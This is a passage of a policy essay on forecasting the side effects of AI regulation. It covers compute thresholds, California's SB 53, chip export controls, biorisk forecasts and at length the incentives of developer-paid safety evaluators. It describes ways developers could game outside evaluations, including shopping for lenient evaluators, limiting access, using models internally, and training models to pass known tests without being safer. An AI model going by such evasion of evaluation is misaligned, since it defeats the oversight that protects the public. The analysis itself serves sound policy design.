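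Heim and Koessler's narrower claim holds up better. The EU's threshold still covered GPT-5 and Grok 4, which were among the strongest models of their time. It works for finding the newest and most expensive models, but not for finding every model that can do something dangerous, because the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. The EU planned for this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models below it.

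GPT-5 appears to fall below California's higher compute threshold, though Epoch calls its estimate of the model's training compute speculative. The law probably still covers OpenAI, since a company that has trained any model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, but some duties apply only to the models that exceed it.

There is no good public evidence that a developer has kept a model small to avoid a threshold, but chipmakers have quickly done the equivalent. The 2022 export rule covered a chip only if it could both perform 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the processing power of its A100 chip, cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. Li (2022), in *U.S. chip export restrictions against China likely to backfire*, an article in Chinese state media, reported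 that Nvidia was exporting to China again within seven weeks of the rule. The US closed that loophole a year later. Nvidia lost little by avoiding the rule because it could reduce one feature that the rule measured and keep most of what its customers wanted. A developer that trains with less compute usually gives up some capability as well, so it has less reason to avoid a threshold this way.

### California's two bills

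California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits if they failed. In August 2024 OpenAI told the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would discourage open release, in which anyone can download a model, because developers would be held responsible for what other people did with it.

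Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by moving their offices out of California, since it applied to any company doing business there. This was a strong objection to the mechanism behind OpenAI's forecast, but it did not address Li's. The veto on September 29, 2024 left all of these forecasts untested.

Newsom signed the successor, SB 53, exactly a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it omits the shutdown requirement and the broad liability that had alarmed critics of the earlier bill. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, saying it would require what leading companies already did.

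After eleven months, that prediction looks right. The main developers published frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Open release has continued too, but the law could hardly have stopped it. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b, the open model OpenAI released in August 2025, was trained with about a twentieth of the compute at which the law starts to apply. Meta announced that it would be more careful about which models it released openly, but this was two months before Newsom signed the bill.

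SB 53 lacks the provisions that prompted the warnings about SB 1047, so its quiet first year doesn't refute them. The newer law may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, since they can be fined for breaking their own commitments. Neither camp emphasized this side effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the wording was ambiguous. Anyone can test whether frameworks are becoming vaguer by comparing each company's successive versions.

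### Scoring the predictions

The table below uses the same five questions and the same symbols as the one for the publishing forecasts.

| Prediction | Who and when | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost Nvidia sales will build up Chinese chip designers | Critics, 2022 | yes | – | ? | partly | yes |
| Money alone will not free China from foreign chip technology | Rasser and Wolf, 2022 | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
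| Export controls will do "enormous damage" to US companies | Huang, 2023 | partly | no | – | partly | partly |
| Parts of the AI Act will spread worldwide | Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022 | partly | – | – | partly | partly |
| The AI Act will cost €31 billion in five years | Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | ? | ? | no | ? | ? |
| Compute will work as a first filter | Heim and Koessler, 2024 | partly | – | – | partly | – |
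| Compute thresholds will soon miss capable models | Hooker, 2024 | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| SB 1047 will drive engineers out of California | OpenAI, 2024 | ? | – | – | ? | ? |
| SB 53 will mostly formalize existing practice | Anthropic, 2025 | yes | – | ? | yes | yes |

Some of these predictions were easy to get right. Anthropic's prediction that a law would change little was a safe one for the first year, and Rasser and Wolf would have been wrong only if China had replaced decades of foreign technology in four years. The critics of chip controls made a riskier prediction because they named an industry that would grow as a result of the policy, and it did. We don't yet know whether it will grow enough to leave China better off.

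### Experts on biological risk

None of these forecasts came with a probability, unlike those in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The participants then made conditional forecasts, first assuming that AI models had reached certain abilities, and then assuming that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

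In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could, for example, match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger protections on AI models. The experts therefore expected these safeguards to remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI added.

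This is much more useful to a lawmaker than a warning of "significant risk", because it quantifies both the problem and the remedy. But its accuracy is almost impossible to judge. If no such epidemic occurs in 2028, a forecast of 0.3% gets a Brier score of 0.000009 and one of 1.5% gets 0.000225, both nearly perfect. Even if the true risk were 1.5% every year, there would be an even chance of 46 years without an epidemic. And we can compare the forecasts with what happens either with safeguards or without them, but not both.

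The institute could check some of the assumptions sooner. Most participants had not expected AI to match the virologists before 2030, but tests in spring 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them. The experts' 1.5% estimate therefore applied to the present.

A follow-up tested whether such ability helps people in a laboratory. Active Site, a research organization, randomly gave some beginners access to AI models from mid-2025 and limited others to the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the others completed the core set of tasks for producing a virus, a difference that chance could easily explain. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the generalists had predicted the results better than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered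 their estimates of the risk in 2028, which suggests that they had expected AI to help more. So the forecasters expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did, and probably expected AI to be of practical help in the laboratory too soon. But models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones.

### Who misjudged the pace of AI

Forecasters in other fields also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with the results.

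| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
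| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with formal validation still to come when Todd wrote |

Superforecasters have the best records on political events, but they and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader who added up to a year to their six-month predictions would have done well. Financial interest thus distorted the leaders' forecasts less than caution distorted those of most outsiders.

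Todd says he erred mainly because AI began to improve faster in 2024 and he could not tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he misread test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so when scores are low, progress can be much faster than it looks.

Todd's comparison is not a random sample of forecasts, and some of his early ones were informal. He thinks his central forecast of the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may have been too high, though he expects the result to fall within his range. But most of the forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. As in the biology trial, AI's abilities advanced faster than its effects on the world, and policy forecasts depend on both.

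### Why pace matters for policy forecasts

A forecast about an AI rule usually depends on an unstated assumption about how fast AI will improve. According to Epoch AI, its index of the best models has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year. A gain of 19 points, the gap between GPT-4 and Kimi K2 Thinking, takes more than three years at the slower rate and under a year and a half at the faster one. The EU took over four years to get from proposing the AI Act to imposing the first duties on general-purpose models. Someone who expected the slower rate could have understood exactly how companies would respond to the Act and still been wrong about which models it would cover.

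The pace also changes how much a delay matters. If export controls keep Chinese models seven months behind, the gap is 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one. According to Rhodium Group, supporters of tight controls, including Anthropic, believe that AI may soon build its own successors, so a lead of months could be decisive. Huang expects more ordinary progress, in which case a few months matter less than keeping Chinese customers. Huang and these supporters could agree on every effect of the controls on chip production and still disagree about the policy.

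Rapid progress also makes it hard to tell afterwards what effect a policy had. Nvidia's yearly revenue rose from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years after January 2023, despite the controls. Huang's prediction of "enormous damage" therefore looks wrong, but Nvidia might have earned billions more with open access to China, and nobody in 2023 could have known that demand elsewhere would grow so much. The boom may also have kept AI companies in California regardless of what the state legislature did.

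Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing places instead of years. Measuring the gap between Chinese and American models, for example, removes progress that both countries share. But China has also benefited directly from American progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they gain through smuggled chips or by training on the output of American models. If much of China's progress comes from American models, we cannot infer from a seven-month gap today how far behind China would be if American companies slowed down. The controls could also look weaker than they are, because training on American models' output would make up for some of the computing power that the controls took away.

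The policies have kept changing. The US tightened its chip controls in 2023. It banned a weaker Nvidia chip in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In 2026 it approved some sales of a stronger chip, then closed the overseas route in November. In 2023 Huang forecast what would happen if China could not buy American chips, but two years later Nvidia still supplied more than half of the Chinese market.

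## How could the side effects of an AI rule be forecast in practice?

Suppose a new law bans the release of any frontier AI model (one of the most capable) until an outside organization, chosen and paid by the developer, has evaluated its safety. Something similar is already happening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Their pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

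The rule's first-order effect would be that someone outside the company checks each model. A forecaster could look for its second-order effects in seven steps:

1. List who pays, who chooses, who judges and who bears the harm.
2. Ask what each of them could do to gain more under the rule.
3. Name the new businesses that could profit from it.
4. Combine the rule with pressures that already exist.
5. Write conditional forecasts with dates and resolution criteria.
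6. Choose indicators that would show trouble early.
7. Set a date for reviewing the rule.

### Who pays, chooses, judges and bears the harm

The developer chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator judges the model, and the public bears most of the harm if a dangerous model is approved. Author fees follow the same pattern. The author chooses the journal, the author or a funder pays it, the journal judges the paper, and readers are harmed if a bad paper is published. In both cases the party being judged pays the judge and can switch to another one.

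The timing of the payment differs, because an evaluator would normally charge the same fee whatever it concluded, like a journal that charges only for submission. Passing a weak model would earn the evaluator nothing extra on this contract, but it might help the evaluator win the next one.

There are also far fewer developers than authors, and each developer needs evaluations repeatedly. A journal that rejects a paper loses one author among thousands, whereas an evaluator with three clients may lose a third of its income by failing one model. Evaluators are therefore under more pressure than journals to approve what they review. But a regulator could examine every evaluation of a frontier model, which nobody could do with millions of papers.

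The state also has more power over AI than over publishing. It can license evaluators, force developers to open their records and block a release, while the main check on Hindawi came from a private index that dropped some of Hindawi's journals. The harm from AI may be harder to undo, because a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded, as a journal can retract a paper. Author fees took about fifteen years to do serious damage, but a developer may release several models in one year, so evaluators could develop bad habits much sooner.

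### What each party could do to gain more

A developer could compare evaluators before hiring one, and pick one whose tests are quick and narrow. It could limit what the evaluator sees, or hand over the model a week before the launch so that any thorough test would cause a delay. It could release many small updates and argue that none of them is a new model. It could also use its best model only inside the company, since the rule applies only to releases.

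An evaluator could advertise its speed, skip the tests most likely to produce awkward results, or sell advice on how to pass. Its employees may hope for better-paid jobs at the developer they are evaluating. A regulator that can't judge the quality of the reports may count them instead.

Developers can improve their chance of passing by shopping around for an evaluator, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose evaluators use different tests, and a borderline model has a 30% chance of passing each one. If the results are independent, a developer that can try up to three evaluators and publish the first pass has a 66% chance of getting one (1 − 0.7³). Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to register an evaluator before testing starts and disclose every result.

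### New businesses and old pressures

Predatory journals depended on thousands of customers who only needed a publication to list on a résumé. A company selling worthless safety certificates would find few buyers among half a dozen famous developers. It would find many more if lawmakers later extended the rule to hundreds of small companies that need a certificate to win contracts and whose models hardly anyone examines.

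The first newcomers would probably be evaluation firms founded by developers' former employees, accounting firms that already audit the developers, and consultants who prepare models for evaluation. The consultants may be the closest equivalent of paper mills, because their business would be learning what evaluators check. A developer could use their advice to train a model to do well on the known tests without making it safer.

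Two existing conditions would make all of this worse. Developers are competing to release models first, so they value fast evaluations, and nobody has settled how to do them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a proposed federal framework, warns that the framework's third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods "that do not yet exist". Without an agreed method, a developer that can choose its evaluator can also choose the method that suits it, so the results can become too favorable even if neither side lies.

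### When an evaluator gains by passing a weak case

A small model shows which parts of the rule matter most. Imagine an evaluator that has privately concluded that a developer's evidence of safety is weak. It compares two risks:

Gain from passing = (chance of losing the client × profit from that client) − (chance of discovery × profit from all clients)

The numbers in this example are invented. If the evaluator fails the model, there is a 40% chance that the developer hires someone else from then on, which would cost the evaluator $20 million in future profit. The expected cost of failing the model is therefore $8 million. If the evaluator passes the model, there is a 5% chance that someone discovers the mistake and the evaluator loses its license, along with $60 million in future profit from its three clients. The expected cost of passing is therefore $3 million, so passing the weak case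 saves the evaluator $5 million on average.

The table changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Expected cost of failing the model | Expected cost of passing it | Gain from passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8 million | $3 million | +$5 million |
| Discovery becomes more likely (20% instead of 5%) | $8 million | $12 million | −$4 million |
| The regulator assigns evaluators, so failing a model loses no business | $0 | $3 million | −$3 million |
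| The evaluator has only this one client | $8 million | $1 million | +$7 million |

With the original numbers, the evaluator is better off failing the model once the chance of discovery exceeds about 13%. The chance could easily be lower than that if nobody repeats the tests, because an unsafe model may be in use for years before it causes a visible disaster. A new evaluator may be more lenient than an established one because it has less to lose, as the last row shows.

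A ban on result-based fees, a popular safeguard, does nothing in this example. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". The evaluator in the example already earns the same fee whether the model passes or fails, and it passes the weak model to keep the client.

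The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which will keep many evaluators honest even when honesty costs them money. It also assumes that the evaluator knows the case is weak. More often, an evaluator would be unsure and would have to decide whether to run another expensive test. The same incentive would discourage it from looking further, as seems to have happened at Hindawi.

### Evidence from factories and bonds

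The Indian state of Gujarat provides the best direct test of this mechanism. In 1996 its High Court began requiring highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hired and paid. Under the rules, auditors needed new certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

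Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years. They randomly put about half of the factories into a new system with four parts:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
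- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

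This is strong evidence that choosing and paying one's own judge corrupts the judgment, and that a new arrangement can largely fix the problem. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because repeat readings do little if a lenient auditor still gets hired more often, and higher pay does little if nobody checks the work.

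AI evaluation lacks the agreed measurement methods that pollution auditors had in Gujarat. If two teams measure sulfur dioxide from the same chimney ten days apart with the same equipment, a large difference is suspicious. But when evaluators test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, their results may differ because they asked different questions. Until evaluators agree on methods, repeat tests will catch fewer bad evaluations and wrongly flag some good ones.

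Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluation than pollution readings are, because they involve more judgment. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, but until the early 1970s investors paid. Moody's switched first, and for a few years it charged issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Xuefeng Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did during those years. They also found that the gap closed after Standard & Poor's switched, because Standard & Poor's ratings rose.

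Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the monitoring team judged securities built from bundles of loans more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay, and found a larger gap where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The model above predicts this, since an agency loses more revenue when it loses a more valuable client.

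A forecast can also draw on the history of reform. After a run of accounting scandals, Congress put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body in 2002. Three former heads of the securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required rating agencies to collect payment upfront, which is similar to a ban on result-based fees. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. If lawmakers first let developers choose their evaluators, they will probably find it hard to take that choice away later.

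### How the bills in Congress compare

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ most in who would evaluate the models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies released them or used them internally. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs's argument that "no industry gets to police itself". Government evaluators have no client to lose, so the bill would remove the main reason to pass a weak case. Because it covers internal use, it would also stop companies from avoiding the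 rule by using a model without releasing it.

But government evaluators would have their own incentives. They would spend their days among a developer's staff, and Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The developer could also offer them jobs at much higher salaries. If the agency struggled to hire enough experts, it would have to choose between delaying releases and testing less. Gujarat is again a warning, because its High Court brought in private auditors after people had concluded that government inspections were failing.

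The other two bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organizations. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the largest developers choose and hire a government-licensed verifier. Some details may change, because Representative Lori Trahan has updated the bill, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service on November 19.

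Several parts of the July text would change the numbers in the model. The verifier must send its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold it. The regulator can order another assessment to check the findings, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat, but it would choose when to do so rather than select cases at random. A verifier can lose its license if AI models it approved turn out to have inadequate protections. These provisions make it riskier for a verifier to pass a weak case. Another provision reduces that risk, because nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe without proving willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

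The license rule could have a side effect too. A verifier keeps its license if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. The safest course for a verifier is therefore to list every conceivable weakness in every report. Regulators would then receive long reports in which serious warnings look much like routine ones.

Anthropic's draft would allow the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. If the government could rarely act on a bad report from an evaluator, developers would also have less reason to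 care whether that evaluator was honest. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because a bad report could lead to severe penalties.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organizations asked for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". That request leaves open who should choose the auditor, which the evidence from Gujarat suggests lawmakers should settle first.

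### Writing the forecasts down

Suppose the invented rule takes effect on January 1, 2028, and lawmakers are considering two versions. In one, developers choose their evaluators, and in the other, the regulator assigns evaluators at random, in proportion to how much work each can take on. The probabilities below are illustrative, and a real exercise would average many people's estimates.

| Outcome by December 31, 2029 | If developers choose | If the regulator assigns |
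|---|---|---|
| Repeat tests contradict at least 10% of passes | 60% | 25% |
| Two evaluators handle at least 75% of all evaluations | 65% | 30% |
| The median evaluation takes at least a third less time in 2029 than in 2028 | 45% | 30% |
| A developer uses a frontier model internally for six months without an outside evaluation | 85% | 85% |

Each outcome needs a clear resolution criterion. For the repeat tests, a second team with the same access and standards would have to conclude that the model should have failed. The regulator could resolve the next two outcomes from a public register of evaluations, and the last from reports that developers would have to file about internal use.

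The probabilities for the repeat tests start from Gujarat, where the share of false passes was about 29% when factories chose their auditors and 6% under the new system. Those figures alone would suggest probabilities of roughly 90% and 10%. The first forecast is lower than that because AI developers and their evaluators are under more public scrutiny than textile plants, and the second is higher because honest teams may disagree about an AI model. The forecast about two dominant evaluators is based on the markets for credit ratings and company audits, where a few firms do most of the work.

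The last row is the same in both columns because the rule covers only releases. A lawmaker worried about internal use should therefore change what the rule covers, as the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act do, instead of arguing about who picks the evaluator.

The small number of developers affects how many evaluations the regulator should repeat. If six developers each release five frontier models a year, there will be 30 evaluations. Repeating 20% of them, as in Gujarat, means six repeats. If one in ten passes is wrong, six repeats have a 47% chance of including at least one wrong pass. Repeating all 30 would be manageable and would raise the chance to 96%.

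Normally we could score only one column of the table, because lawmakers would adopt only one version. We could score both if lawmakers had the regulator assign evaluators for a random half of the releases during the first two years and let developers choose for the rest. Each version would then cover about 30 evaluations. With error rates like Gujarat's, repeat tests would reveal about nine false passes in one group and two in the other, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Thirty evaluations per version would probably be too few to detect a smaller difference.

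### Early signs and review dates

Two years is a long time to wait for the first results, so the regulator should also watch for signs that appear sooner. Gujarat and Hindawi suggest several:

- **Scores just under the limit.** False readings in Gujarat clustered slightly below the legal standard. If many models score barely below the level at which a developer would have to add safeguards, someone should repeat those tests first.
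- **Fees below the cost of the work.** An evaluator that charges less than its tests would cost in staff and computing time is probably not running all of them.
- **Fast and uniform evaluations.** This sign appeared at Hindawi two years before the company investigated. A difficult model should take longer to evaluate than a simple one.
- **Developers that switch after bad news.** If developers change evaluators much more often after a critical report than after a favorable one, they are shopping for leniency.
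- **Limits on access.** The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to describe any material limits on what they could see. If these notes become longer or more frequent, developers may be hiding more.

Forecasters will soon be able to practice on the pledges to the White House. Once the six companies have named their auditors, anyone can check which of those auditors already sell them other services. Because the pledges set no date for finishing the audits, it is reasonable to forecast, with a probability of perhaps 80%, that at most two of the six companies will have published an auditor's findings by June 30, 2027.

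For the invented rule, a first review in January 2029 could use the early signs, and a second in January 2030 could use the scored forecasts. Lawmakers should decide beforehand what each result would trigger. For example, the law could say that the regulator takes over choosing the evaluators if repeat tests contradict more than one pass in ten. Otherwise, the developers and their critics will spend the review arguing about what the results mean.

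The July FRONTIER Act already includes some reviews. The regulator would have to revisit its requirements for developers' safety frameworks every year and the bill's size thresholds every two years. A congressional watchdog would report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are. But the bill would only let the regulator raise the thresholds, including the one for training compute, not lower them. Since small models keep catching up with older large ones, the regulator is more likely to need to lower the compute threshold.

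### Could the list become an excuse to do nothing?

These steps will produce a long list of ways a rule could fail, which its opponents can use to argue against having any rule at all. Hirschman showed how readily critics make such arguments, and in 2002 Britain's Office of Fair Trading left the journal market alone because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

One reply is to ask the same questions about having no rule. Without a rule, the developer chooses the safety tests, pays for them and judges the results, and it earns money by releasing the model. That arrangement has side effects too, and a fair comparison would list them alongside those of the rule. An evaluator who passes some weak models may still stop others. But an evaluation so unreliable that it only reassures people could be worse than none.

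Adopting a rule in stages is more practical. Lawmakers can apply it to a few developers first, measure the side effects, and then extend, tighten or drop it. The July FRONTIER Act does part of this by requiring verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Starting slowly also gives evaluators time to develop methods, as chemical companies used advance notice to find substitutes for ozone-destroying gases.

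But waiting is risky when the harm may be permanent. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At the recent pace, 18 months is long enough for another advance as large as the one from GPT-4 to Kimi K2 Thinking. The bill partly addresses this by giving the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Putting those powers first makes sense because the government can lift a mistaken halt within days, but nobody can recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

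Temporary arrangements also tend to last when they are profitable, as transformative agreements did. Developers allowed to choose their evaluators for a trial period will have a similar reason to prolong it. The law should therefore require the regulator to assign evaluators if Congress does nothing by the review date, since developers like that arrangement less. To keep choosing their own, developers would then have to produce evidence that their choices had worked.
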